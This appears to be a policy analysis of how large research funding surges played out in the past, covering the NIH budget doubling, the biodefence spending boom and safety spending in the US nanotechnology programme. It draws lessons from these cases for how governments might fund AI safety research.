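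The NIH doubling probably raised pay less than the defence programmes did. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that the surge after the Soviet satellite Sputnik drew on a mainly domestic workforce and raised salaries greatly, whereas American laboratories in 2000 could recruit worldwide. The gap between the two measures of real growth implies that biomedical research prices rose by about 20% during the doubling while consumer prices rose by about 13%, which is consistent with some effect on pay. But the indices don't show that the doubling caused the difference, and larger grants may have paid for more staff and equipment as well as higher salaries.

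A price effect of this kind would make each dollar of safety funding buy less research, even if the safety budget grew. In the earlier invented example, AI funding doubled and safety funding rose from 20 to 30. If competition for AI researchers raised the cost of each project by 20%, the 30 would buy only as much as 25 did before, so safety research would grow by a quarter instead of by half.

### Did the money produce better research?

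Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump. Biology and medicine received a growing share of the basic research budget, but their share of American scientific papers did not increase. Freeman and Van Reenen take this as a sign that the doubling achieved less than slower growth might have. They add that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, or how good they would have been.

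Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, tried to supply that missing comparison. The study covered 14,547 scientists, including some who won their first R01 before the doubling, in 1995–97, and others who did so towards its end, in 2001–03. Lerchenmueller matched each winner with about two scientists of the same sex who had some NIH support but no R01, had similar records of publication, citation and novelty, and worked at institutions of similar standing. He then counted what each scientist published over about five years and tested whether the winners' lead over their matches had changed between the two periods.

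Winners published 2.6 times as many papers as their matches before the doubling, but only 2.3 times as many afterwards. With further adjustments, the estimated effect was 14% fewer papers, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty, measured by counting new combinations of the subject keywords that librarians assign to papers. The losses were 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists. Lerchenmueller argues that when grants became easier to win, the best scientists no longer needed to take risks and chose safer projects.

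The "14% fewer papers" figure is relative to the matched scientists. In the study's own averages, the winners' output rose by about 4%, but their lead shrank because the matched scientists' output rose by about 19%. The matched scientists also had NIH support, so the doubling may well have helped them too, in which case the comparison counts a benefit of the money as a harm. Lerchenmueller rejects this possibility because the matched scientists' later work was slightly worse in citations and novelty, but the same averages show their citations rising. The evidence of harm is better for novelty, which fell in both groups and further among the winners.

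One problem with this explanation is that first R01 grants hardly became easier to win. The success rate for these applicants averaged about 19% in 1995–97 and 21% in 2001–03, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. The timing also fits poorly, because scientists who won grants in 2001–03 did much of the work after the budget had flattened, when they were worrying about renewal. Fear of losing a laboratory can also make people choose safe projects, and the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of abundant funding.

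Zerhouni defended the doubling by saying it built capacity. He wrote that the new buildings and the people trained in them were opening up entirely new fields of research. The doubling also left NIH with a permanently larger budget. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, the budget grew by 66% in real terms and then lost 10.9% by 2007, which left it almost 50% larger than in 1998. These figures don't support their claim that inflation undid much of the increase.

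There is good evidence that NIH money leads to useful inventions, although sometimes many years later. Sampat's review describes a study that used quirks in NIH's scoring system, which sometimes give one field more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. The study found that an additional $10 million produced 2.3 more patents held by companies. At that rate, the $13.5 billion that the doubling had added to NIH's annual budget by 2003 would yield about 3,100 patents for every year it was maintained. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a very large, sudden increase works as well as a small one.

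The results for drugs are similar. Of the drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023, 59% had a patent that cited NIH-funded work. Researchers found that 51% had a patent citing work funded by at least one grant that a 40% smaller NIH would not have made. A single citation is weak evidence that a drug needed the grant, though, and those grants accounted for a quarter or more of the cited publications for only about 12% of the drugs.

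This evidence supports a larger NIH, but it has little bearing on Freeman and Van Reenen's objection, which is to doubling the budget in five years rather than ten. Slower growth would presumably also have led to the patents and drugs, perhaps a little later, and would have left fewer scientists stranded after 2003. Sampat, who thinks well of NIH's contribution to medicine, still calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and describes the pressure within NIH to get money spent each year. On balance, the doubling left American medicine with more research capacity than before, but it harmed the scientists who arrived last more than was necessary.

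### The case for growing slowly

Freeman and Van Reenen mainly argue that the cost of expanding rises faster than the speed of expansion. Opening one new laboratory takes staff time, recruitment and equipment, and opening five at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive. Economists often model this cost as proportional to the square of each year's growth. In the model above, growing by 20 a year for five years would then have a total cost of 5 × 20², or 2,000 units. Growing by 10 a year for ten years would reach the same budget at a total cost of 10 × 10², or 1,000 units.

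Slower growth also makes the later drop smaller and shorter. If the model agency doubled its budget over ten years, as supporters in Congress had first proposed for NIH, its money for new grants would fall from 55 to 45 when growth stopped. That 18% drop would last two years, compared with a 31% drop lasting three years under the faster doubling.

The slower agency would have less money for research in the meantime, spending 1,550 over the first ten years compared with 1,800 for the faster one. Somebody who thinks a problem is urgent, as many people who work on AI safety do, might reasonably accept considerable waste to get results sooner. Freeman and Van Reenen concede in a note that a sudden increase would be the better choice if most of the cost of research were a fixed outlay that nobody could recover, such as a building. They doubt that this describes research as a whole, where most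 of the work depends on people.

They recommend that governments stop aiming to double budgets and instead choose a level of research spending relative to the size of the economy, then move towards it smoothly. Congress sets budgets one year at a time and cannot easily promise this, so they suggest adding a small sum to each grant for universities to keep in a stabilisation fund, which would support laboratories when growth ends. They also propose redirecting some of the tax relief for company research into a fund for basic science. They admit there is little evidence on how well either fund would work.

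They also advise agencies choosing between two equally good proposals to fund the younger scientist, who has more years in which to use what they learn from the project. And they would have agencies consider how applicants will respond before deciding between a few large grants and many small ones. NSF chose larger grants after 2001, partly so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. But by 2006 the share of proposals it funded had fallen from 30% to 21%, and scientists were writing more of them.

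## How far researchers change subject when money moves

A government that reserves money for AI safety gets more safety research only if someone does work they would not otherwise have done. If NSF opened a $20 million call for research on detecting deception in language models, newcomers might start their careers in the subject, or established researchers might switch to it. Other applicants might relabel projects they had already planned. The money might also go to people who already study deception. They would do more research if they had been short of funds, and about the same amount if the new grant replaced an old one.

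A budget table would show the same $20 million in every case, so an analyst would need the winners' publications from before and after the award to tell the cases apart.

| Response | Publications before | Publications after |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers enter | Few or none | On the new subject |
| Established researchers switch | On other subjects | On the new subject |
| Researchers relabel | On other subjects | Still on other subjects |
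| Specialists get the money | On the subject already | More, if money had been short |

The analyst would also need the same records for unsuccessful applicants, because some researchers would have moved to a fashionable subject without a grant.

Proposals alone cannot show whether researchers have changed subject or only relabelled their work, and they probably exaggerate how much research changes. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares project descriptions with the resulting publications in European Union and NIH programmes. Funding policy clearly changed the project descriptions, but it changed the publications less. The study attributes this gap to constraints on how health research is produced. Relabelling would produce the same gap, and auditors have found mislabelled projects in the US nanotechnology programme.

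Researchers don't often change subject when there is no new funding call to prompt them. RPI's *Advancing the Science of Science* (2017) describes an analysis of scientists' careers in which few left their original focus. Those who did moved gradually and kept working on favourite topics.

### The price of a change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) tried to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change research direction. He used records of NIH's requests for applications, which invite proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Each request in the study set aside roughly $2–3 million.

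NIH staff told Myers that these calls come mainly from members of Congress asking for work on particular diseases and from staff looking for gaps where NIH has no active grants. Calls often combine the two. For example, after the Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered many other microbes.

Myers measured how far each call was from a scientist's past work with an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. The appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, as

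Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

The sum runs over all topics *j*. λ reflects how often a topic occurs in the document, and *f* is how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. All else equal, a shared topic that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score, so two papers that both discuss Zika are rated much closer than two that both discuss cells.

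Myers then examined who applied, using about 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. The model relates the chance of applying to the scientist's similarity to the call, the money on offer and the expected number of rivals. A large call attracts more rivals, which puts some people off. When Myers left expected rivals out of the model, the measured effect of money fell by about 40%.

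Similarity mattered far more than money. In the versions of the model that standardise both and allow for rivals, a one-standard-deviation difference in similarity changed the chance of applying by three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in money. The effect was concentrated among the closest specialists. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

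The ratio of the two effects shows how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subject. A change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working-paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The two figures are consistent, because three more R01 grants of the average size in 2003 would cost about $1 million. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a 30% change would cost roughly $4 million, more than any of NIH's common grants provides.

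One standard deviation is not a big change of subject. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The closest next project is a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, and an average one is a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. By this estimate, the virologist would need four times the expected funding to prefer the HIV-related project to the dengue trial.

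NIH paid far less than that premium. Awards made through its calls were only about 8% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year, or 12% to 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. A small premium can be enough because NIH doesn't need to attract the typical scientist. The average applicant to a call competed with about two dozen others, so NIH needed to interest only a small number of people whose work was already close to the call's topic.

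These calls changed what the winners studied. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Myers also concluded that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

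It is unclear how long the change lasts. Myers wrote in 2019 that it faded after four to five years, but the lecture slides in Myers (2023), *The Economics of Science*, describe the changes of direction as persistent. The published analysis follows scientists for only five years, so both descriptions could fit the same results.

The estimate has several limits as a guide to AI. It comes from biomedicine, where a piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a machine learning group can use the same processors for almost any topic. It also covers only small calls. Researchers might come to believe a subject has a future after a lasting funding surge, but not after a single $3 million call. And NIH staff chose topics partly because scientists had neglected them. If scientists disliked those topics for reasons other than the difficulty of switching, part of the $1 million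 compensates for that dislike, and the cost of changing direction is lower.

The model also holds constant what scientists could get by applying elsewhere, but reallocation changes this. A biologist whose usual programme has lost a quarter of its budget may take up a new subject for an ordinary grant. Researchers who lose their usual funding also have more reason to relabel their existing work. Moving money from other sciences should therefore produce more switching and more relabelling than the same amount of new money would.

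### The rush into biodefence

The United States moved much more money into research on defence against biological weapons after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. In 2003 Congress gave NIH about $1.5 billion for this research, mostly through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The 2003 budget figure excludes $371 million for buildings, and the 2005 grant counts are estimates.

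| | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget, $ million | 33 | 187 | 1,162 | 1,600 | 1,658 |
| Other NIAID budget, $ million | 1,744 | 2,153 | 2,445 | 2,542 | 2,646 |
| Biodefence project grants | 82 | 190 | 491 | 741 | 887 |
| Other project grants | 3,168 | 3,398 | 3,478 | 3,376 | 3,280 |

The biodefence budget grew fiftyfold in five years, while the number of project grants grew elevenfold. In 2005, only 29% of the biodefence money went to these grants. NIAID was also paying for high-security laboratories and regional research centres.

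In March 2005, 758 microbiologists signed *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, published in *Science* by Altman, Bassler and colleagues. They argued that money and scientists were leaving research of greater value to public health. They counted a rise in grants mentioning priority bioweapons agents, from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 since 2001. Over the same periods, grants for non-biodefence model microbes fell from 490 to 289, and grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists from NIH's own laboratories had joined the criticism. Zerhouni, the NIH director, agreed to meet the organisers.

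NIAID replied that the biodefence money was new and that without it NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003. It also objected to the signatories' count, which covered four review panels even though the number handling grants on bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30. The signatories had searched abstracts for keywords, but some abstracts mention plague without describing research on the microbe that causes it. They had also compared a five-year period with one of four years and four months.

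The last objection explains only part of the fall, since scaling the later period up to five years still leaves a drop of 32% for model microbes and 16% for other pathogens. The objection about review panels is more serious, because researchers may have sent similar proposals to panels that the signatories did not count. Miller, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, compared the two data sets and found no clear picture.

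NIAID was right about the money, since its budget for research outside biodefence grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005. But scientists may still have left other fields, because a scientist who moves to anthrax stops doing something else, whoever pays. Between 2003 and 2005, NIAID's biodefence grants rose by 396 while its other grants fell by 198. NIAID attributed the fall to rising costs within a flattening budget. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields, it did not deny this and said such movement was normal in science. Both sides counted grants, but resolving the dispute would have required tracking individual scientists.

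Some of the growth in biodefence involved no change of subject. Before 2003, NIAID paid for many studies of anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget. It then moved them to the biodefence budget and used the freed microbiology money for other grants. The biodefence category also covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza and salmonella. Funding for salmonella research rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and much of the increase was due to biodefence.

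An AI agency could do the same thing openly. If NSF created a $20 million safety set-aside and used it to pay for existing robustness grants, the official safety share would rise at once. The money this freed could go to any kind of AI research.

The surge produced more papers, but at a higher cost for each. *Pathogen Security* describes an analysis by Dias and colleagues, who found that anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 after 2002. The figure fell from 14 to 6 for Ebola, and from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*, a bacterium outside the new security rules. Dias and colleagues were mainly studying the cost of those rules and acknowledged that their data were soft. New laboratories and vaccine development also cost money without producing many papers. Still, the fall was much steeper for anthrax than for *Klebsiella*, which suggests that the field's capacity to turn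 extra money into useful research grew more slowly than its budget.

### Who could do more AI safety research?

Few people work on AI safety full time. By one estimate, about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Another 500 worked on governance and other non-technical questions in 2025. Many of them already have jobs in companies and non-profit organisations, so fewer could take up a university grant. But such a count can easily leave out professors who work on safety part time.

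In the earlier invented example, safety research needed an additional $60 million to reach 5% of AI funding. If a full-time researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads and some computing, that money would pay for 240 people, which is 40% of the technical safety field in 2025 and more than twice the number the field had been adding each year. Existing specialists could not absorb that much money in a year or two, so newcomers and researchers who switch subject would have to do most of the work, unless applicants relabelled other work as safety.

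Many capable junior researchers want to work on AI safety, but safety organisations have too few senior people to supervise them, so some hire only those who need little guidance. A grant can pay a student's stipend within months, but training a good supervisor takes years.

Students from other disciplines face a further obstacle because doctoral programmes penalise applicants who change discipline, according to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026). Those who are admitted are less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. A philosopher or physicist who wants to work on alignment may therefore gain more from a summer in a safety group than from a larger stipend. A computer science student who moves from image recognition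 to interpretability has not changed discipline and should have less trouble.

Professors of machine learning could relieve the shortage of supervisors, because they already run groups and train students. Their field has changed direction before. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, the use of large neural networks that now dominates AI. Most kept only a 25% to 50% overlap with their earlier work. Less successful researchers appeared more likely to adapt, while prominent scientists and large, long-standing teams moved more slowly. This is much more movement than Myers's virologist would suggest, though the two studies measure distance differently. But deep learning offered researchers better results and good careers, which a safety grant may not.

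If the same pattern holds for safety, a funding call that rewards an applicant's past record would favour the researchers least inclined to switch. Smaller grants open to less established researchers would probably produce more real changes of subject, but also more failed projects.

How well skills transfer depends on the work. The team from the earlier example that makes image classifiers more robust already knows how to train models, build data sets and check whether a result is a fluke. It could use all of these skills to build a deception detector, but it would still have to learn how to tell deception from an honest mistake and how to get a model to deceive under controlled conditions. Work on evaluation and interpretability is close enough to ordinary machine learning for a good group to contribute within a year or so. Theoretical work on what it means for a system to pursue an intended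 aim is further from ordinary machine learning, so a grant is less likely to attract good work on it quickly.

Companies complicate this because they compete for the same people. They can pay experienced researchers far more than universities do, and a funding surge tends to raise pay further. They also have more computing, and their staff can examine the inner workings of models that outsiders can only query. A public grant may therefore train a researcher who leaves for a company on graduation. The public still gains something if that person continues to work on safety, although their work will not count toward the safety share. If they make models more capable instead, the grant has added to the supply of people for ordinary AI development. Universities keep an advantage in work that needs less computing or that a company has little reason to publish, and grants that include computing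 time would let them study a wider range of questions.

Some think the main limit is a shortage of researchers, and would have governments expand funding slowly, paying first for doctoral places, fellowships and supervisors' time. They can point to anthrax research, where budgets grew faster than output, and to Myers's finding that money alone does very little to make scientists change subject. Others think the main limit is money, and reply that researchers already want to do this work but cannot get paid for it. A British call for alignment research, for instance, drew many more applications than it could fund. In their view, grants have to come before supervisors, because nobody becomes a senior safety researcher without years of funding.

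In the first year or two of a funding surge, narrow safety research is probably limited more by a shortage of experienced people than by money. Over five years or more, steady funding can produce more of them. Money is likely to limit research on trustworthy AI in the broad sense from the start, because thousands of machine learning researchers could work on it with little retraining.

An agency could compare success rates to check whether it is short of safety researchers or short of money. In 2004 NIAID funded 25.9% of biodefence applications and 23.5% of others, so biodefence grants were hardly easier to win despite the extra money. If an agency funded most applicants to a safety call but only a quarter of applicants to other AI calls, it would have reason to suspect a shortage of safety researchers. A low success rate would be weaker evidence of a shortage of money, because proposals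 relabelled as safety also increase the number of applications. Reviewers would have to judge how many of the rejected projects were good safety research before the agency could conclude that a larger budget would fund more of it.

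## How safety research fared inside the US nanotechnology programme

Nanotechnology is the closest precedent for a government promoting a new technology while also paying for research into its dangers. It involves controlling matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave differently than they do in larger pieces. Gold, which is normally inert, becomes highly reactive, and some particles are small enough to enter cells or cross from the blood into the brain. The US government quadrupled its funding for nanotechnology within ten years. It also published a yearly figure for safety research, which NSF's AI budget lacks.

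### A programme without its own money

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget for 2001. Congress gave eight agencies $464 million for it that year, and funding peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 before declining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The initiative has no budget of its own, and its funding total is the sum of what agencies choose to spend on nanotechnology.

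Congress gave the initiative a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. The law requires a yearly report on spending by category and regular outside reviews. An advisory panel's duties include judging whether the programme is dealing adequately with environmental and ethical concerns. The law set no minimum for spending on safety research, and it authorised spending for only five agencies. The Defense Department, NIH and the other agencies it left out had provided 46% of the initiative's funding in 2003.

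Agencies report their spending in "program component areas", such as nanomaterials, manufacturing and research facilities. Since 2005 they have reported research on environmental, health and safety risks separately. A project belongs in that category if its primary purpose is to understand and address the risks of nanotechnology. Each agency sorts its own projects and sends totals to the White House budget office. The office's analysts reviewed the totals but not the individual projects, according to *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

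### The safety share from 2005 to 2026

The figures up to 2016 come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, and the later ones from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the latest yearly report. The 2005 safety figure of about $35 million is inferred from GAO's statement that the $59 million projected for 2008 was 68% above the 2005 level.

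| Year | Total, $ million | Safety, $ million | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,200 | about 35 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 1,424 | 48.3 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 1,555 | 67.9 | 4.4% |
| 2009, without stimulus | 1,702 | 74.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 90.2 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 1,847 | 88.0 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 1,857 | 109.9 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 1,550 | 115.1 | 7.4% |
| 2014 | 1,574 | 102.1 | 6.5% |
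| 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 | 98.9 | 6.6% |
| 2016 (request) | 1,495 | 105.4 | 7.0% |
| 2024 | 2,248 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 | 15.5 | 1.1% |

Between 2006 and 2010, safety spending rose from $37.7 million, about 3% of the programme's total, to about $90 million, about 5%. Inflation explains little of the increase, because the 2006 figure was worth only about $43 million in 2010 prices, according to a second audit, GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012). Total spending grew by $561.5 million and safety spending by $52.5 million, so safety received 9.3% of the added money, more than three times its 2006 share. Agencies made this increase without any law reserving money for safety.

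The 2009 economic stimulus lowered safety's share of nanotechnology funding that year from 4.4% to 3.9%. It added $511.3 million for nanotechnology, of which only $12.0 million, or 2.3%, went to safety. The share depended heavily on which agency received the money. The Energy Department put $0.2 million of its $293.2 million into safety research, while NIH put in $8.4 million of its $73.4 million, or 11%.

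When the programme's total spending stopped growing after 2010, safety's share held steady and then rose. By 2013, total spending had fallen by 19% while safety spending had grown by 28%, bringing the share to 7.4%, the highest in the table. About half of the rise came from the increase in safety spending and half from the fall in total spending.

Part of that rise is weak evidence that agencies valued safety more. The Defense Department reported $426 million of nanotechnology research in 2012 and only $170 million in 2013, a drop that accounts for five-sixths of that year's fall in the total. The department had never spent much on safety. For 2009, it planned to spend $1.8 million of its $431 million that way. If the department is left out of the total, safety's share rose only from about 7.7% to 8.3% between 2012 and 2013. Officials also switched to new categories for 2013, so the two years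 are not strictly comparable.

Safety's share of nanotechnology funding had fallen sharply by 2024. Total funding was well above its 2010 level, but safety spending was little more than half its 2015 level. NIH and the Defense and Energy departments had supplied nearly all of the net growth in funding since 2015, but they put 1.3% of their 2024 nanotechnology money into safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent $4.3 million on safety that year, down from $17.6 million in 2010, and NSF's safety spending had halved to $13.5 million.

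Some of the decline is due to changes in labelling. The safety category is now called "Responsible Development", and it may not cover exactly the same work. The Food and Drug Administration also changed how it counts. Its officials told GAO for the 2012 audit that they reported all of its nanotechnology research as safety research, but in 2024 it reported only $1.7 million of $12.4 million that way. Counting all $12.4 million as safety research would raise the 2024 share to 2.9%, still less than half the 2015 figure.

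For 2026 the administration requested $15.5 million for safety research, with nothing for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Actual spending was probably higher, because Congress rejected the large cut proposed for the National Science Foundation.

### How agencies miscounted safety research

Senators asked GAO for the 2008 audit after outside researchers questioned the official safety figures. GAO staff read the abstracts or applications of all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in 2006, and discussed the questionable ones with agency officials. They concluded that 22 of the projects, worth $6.5 million, did not primarily address the risks of nanotechnology. NSF had funded 20 of the 22, and those 20 made up 30% of its reported safety spending.

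Many of these projects used nanotechnology to deal with some other danger. Some developed water filters or ways to clean contaminated soil, and the two NIOSH funded included work on sensors for toxic gas. This work might protect people, but it would not reveal whether nanoparticles are harmful. An AI budget would contain the same error if it counted the Genesis Mission's pathogen detection project as research on the dangers of AI.

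The mistakes arose from how agencies had to categorise their research. Until 2004, they sorted it under nine "grand challenges", one of which was using nanotechnology to improve the environment. The categories introduced in 2005 had no such heading, though many of the projects under it were still running. Programme managers told GAO that they had put these projects under safety because no other category fitted better. They also had no guidance on how to divide a project with several aims. For instance, NSF's 16 nanotechnology research centres often did some safety research alongside a lot of other work.

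Removing the doubtful $6.5 million lowers the 2006 share from 2.8% to 2.3%. But the official figure also left out relevant work. The FDA paid for 15 studies of nanomaterials between 2004 and 2007 from its operating budget, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH's research on drug delivery produced information on toxicity as a by-product. In 2007 the White House budget office asked agencies for all research on safety questions, whatever its main purpose. They identified $67 million for 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety*.

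The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, applied a stricter test. Its chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard, told Congress that only 62 of the 246 projects on the government's broad list were highly relevant to safety. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, also counted relevant projects that the government had missed. Dividing each estimate by the same total gives five different shares for a single year:

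| What counts as safety research in 2006 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant projects on the government's list | 12.8 | 0.9% |
| Highly relevant projects, including those the government missed | 20.4 | 1.5% |
| The official figure without GAO's doubtful projects | 31.2 | 2.3% |
| The official figure | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| All research on safety questions, whatever its main purpose | 67 | 5.0% |

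The highest figure is five times the lowest.

GAO found much the same problem in 2012, when it examined 236 projects that seven agencies had reported as safety research in 2010. For 43 of them, or 18%, it was not clear that risk was the main subject. These projects accounted for $15.5 million of the $91.4 million that the agencies had reported to GAO. NSF officials said they counted a project if it had some relevance to safety. Other projects developed new drugs, and the auditors could not tell how much of the research concerned the drugs' safety rather than their effectiveness.

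Agencies also followed different accounting rules. NSF and NIST could assign part of a project to safety, but NIH had to put each project in a single category. Some figures showed the money an agency had permission to spend, while others showed the money it had committed. NIH found its safety projects with a keyword search, which missed at least one relevant subproject. GAO concluded that these problems made it hard to assess changes in safety funding over time.

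That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the broad trend. The doubtful projects made up 18% of reported safety money in 2006 and 17% in 2010. Removing them from both years lowers safety's 2010 share from 4.7% to about 3.9%, but the share still rises by 1.6 percentage points over the four years, compared with 1.9 in the official figures. GAO worded its doubts more mildly in 2012, so the two tests may not have been equally strict. Even so, an error of similar size in both years distorts the level of spending much more than its growth.

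After its first audit, GAO made one recommendation, that the White House science office give agencies better guidance on what to report as safety research. The office broadly agreed with the findings and promised to review the matter, but it issued no new guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". In 2012 GAO recommended that the office coordinate measurable targets for safety research and estimates of what the necessary work would cost. It closed both recommendations as "not implemented" too, after an official confirmed in June 2016 that there were no targets or estimates beyond what earlier plans and budget tables contained. Without a cost estimate, nobody could judge whether $100 million a year was enough.

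### The attempt to reserve 10% for safety

In 2008, Bart Gordon, the chairman of the House science committee, threatened to require that 10% of nanotechnology funding go to safety research, according to Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008). The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies and the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, supported the figure. Companies had reason to want more research, since many feared that unanswered safety questions would lead to unpredictable regulation or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food.

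Maynard asked for at least $50 million a year to answer specific questions that were urgent for regulators and companies, such as how to make and dispose of nanomaterials safely. The rest of the 10% would pay for more exploratory research within an overall plan. He argued that reserving the money would not be enough, because the agencies best suited to much of this work, such as NIOSH and EPA, were already overstretched. Somebody would also need the power to move money to them from richer agencies.

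Floyd Kvamme, a venture capitalist who co-chaired the president's science advisory council, called a fixed percentage for safety research "arbitrary" and "overly prescriptive". He said that officials could not neatly separate safety projects from other research, and that the initiative only coordinated agencies that set their own budgets. He also warned against increasing safety funding too fast, partly because safety studies depend on instruments and basic knowledge from other work. He expected safety's share to keep rising as companies took over more of the applications research.

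Some supporters of the 10% figure were wary of making it rigid. Sean Murdock, who led the NanoBusiness Alliance, called it a reasonable estimate but wanted a research plan to set the actual amount, which would vary by agency. The Environmental Defense Fund preferred a fixed dollar amount of at least $100 million.

The budget request for 2009 shows why Kvamme's point about the initiative's lack of power mattered. Agencies planned to spend $1,527 million on nanotechnology, including $76.4 million on safety, so a 10% rule would have required another $76.3 million for safety. The Defense and Energy departments together had almost half of the total but planned to spend only $4.8 million on safety. Raising each department's safety share to 10% would have supplied $69.4 million of the increase. Unless Congress let somebody transfer that money to NIOSH or EPA, two departments with little experience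 of safety research would have had to do most of the extra work. The 2003 law that Gordon wanted to amend also did not cover the Defense Department's nanotechnology research.

A percentage target would also have given agencies a strong reason to define safety loosely. Under the budget office's broad count, the 2006 share was already 5.0%, halfway to the target, without any additional research.

Maynard's case looks stronger with hindsight because Kvamme's forecast held for only a few years. Safety's share rose until 2013 and was still close to 7% in the 2016 request. But research on applications then grew from under 24% of the public programme in 2016 to over 38% in 2024, and safety's share fell to a third of its former level. A 10% rule would have required $225 million for safety in 2024, four times what agencies spent, and even a 5% rule would have doubled their spending. A set-aside would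 have been most useful long after the debate, when Congress and the agencies were paying less attention to nanotechnology's risks.

The April 2008 draft of the House bill, as Maynard described it, made a coordinator responsible for ensuring that safety received at least 10%. The White House opposed the requirement, and the version the committee approved on 7 May left it out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008) still called for a plan with costs for each objective and agency. It would also have created a public database of safety projects and their funding histories, which would have let outsiders repeat GAO's check every year. The House passed the bill by 407 to 6, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *House Amends Nano Law to Strengthen Focus on Health, Environmental Risks* (2008).

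Congress never enacted it. A similar Senate bill also failed, as did later attempts, up to 2015, to renew the 2003 law. The law's spending authorisations ran out after 2008, but agencies kept funding nanotechnology through their ordinary budgets.

### What the safety money left behind

Agencies reported about $845 million in funding for safety research between 2006 and 2015, including the stimulus money. Some laboratories and working relationships from that period have survived. By 2008, NIH's Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory was developing ways to test nanomaterials for cancer treatment with FDA and NIST. The National Science and Technology Council's 2026 report still lists the laboratory, along with an FDA nanotechnology facility. The working group through which agencies coordinate safety research has existed since 2003.

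Test methods improved more slowly. Laboratories need reference materials, which are samples with known properties, to check that their instruments agree. None of the 97 projects that GAO accepted as safety research in 2006 was developing certified reference materials, although NIH and NIST had begun working on standard materials for nanoparticles by the time of the audit. NIH officials said this collaboration might not have happened as easily without the working group's meetings. NIOSH also worked with the federal workplace safety regulator on guidelines for handling nanomaterials.

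Progress was slowest on computer models that predict how a nanoparticle will interact with living things, which would spare scientists from testing every new material. In 2008 the International Council on Nanotechnology, based at Rice University, estimated that these models would need at least ten years of research. In 2012 GAO still found few tools for studying nanomaterials' effects. By then the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had chosen 13 common nanomaterials as priorities for testing, a practical way to make progress without a general theory of what makes a particle dangerous.

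The number of toxicologists the programme trained is harder to determine, because GAO counted projects and dollars, not people. NSF funded six university centres for nanotechnology safety, and their students presumably learned skills that are useful elsewhere, such as in studying tiny plastic particles. Counting the former students who still work on toxic materials would measure the programme's lasting effect better than another year of budget totals.

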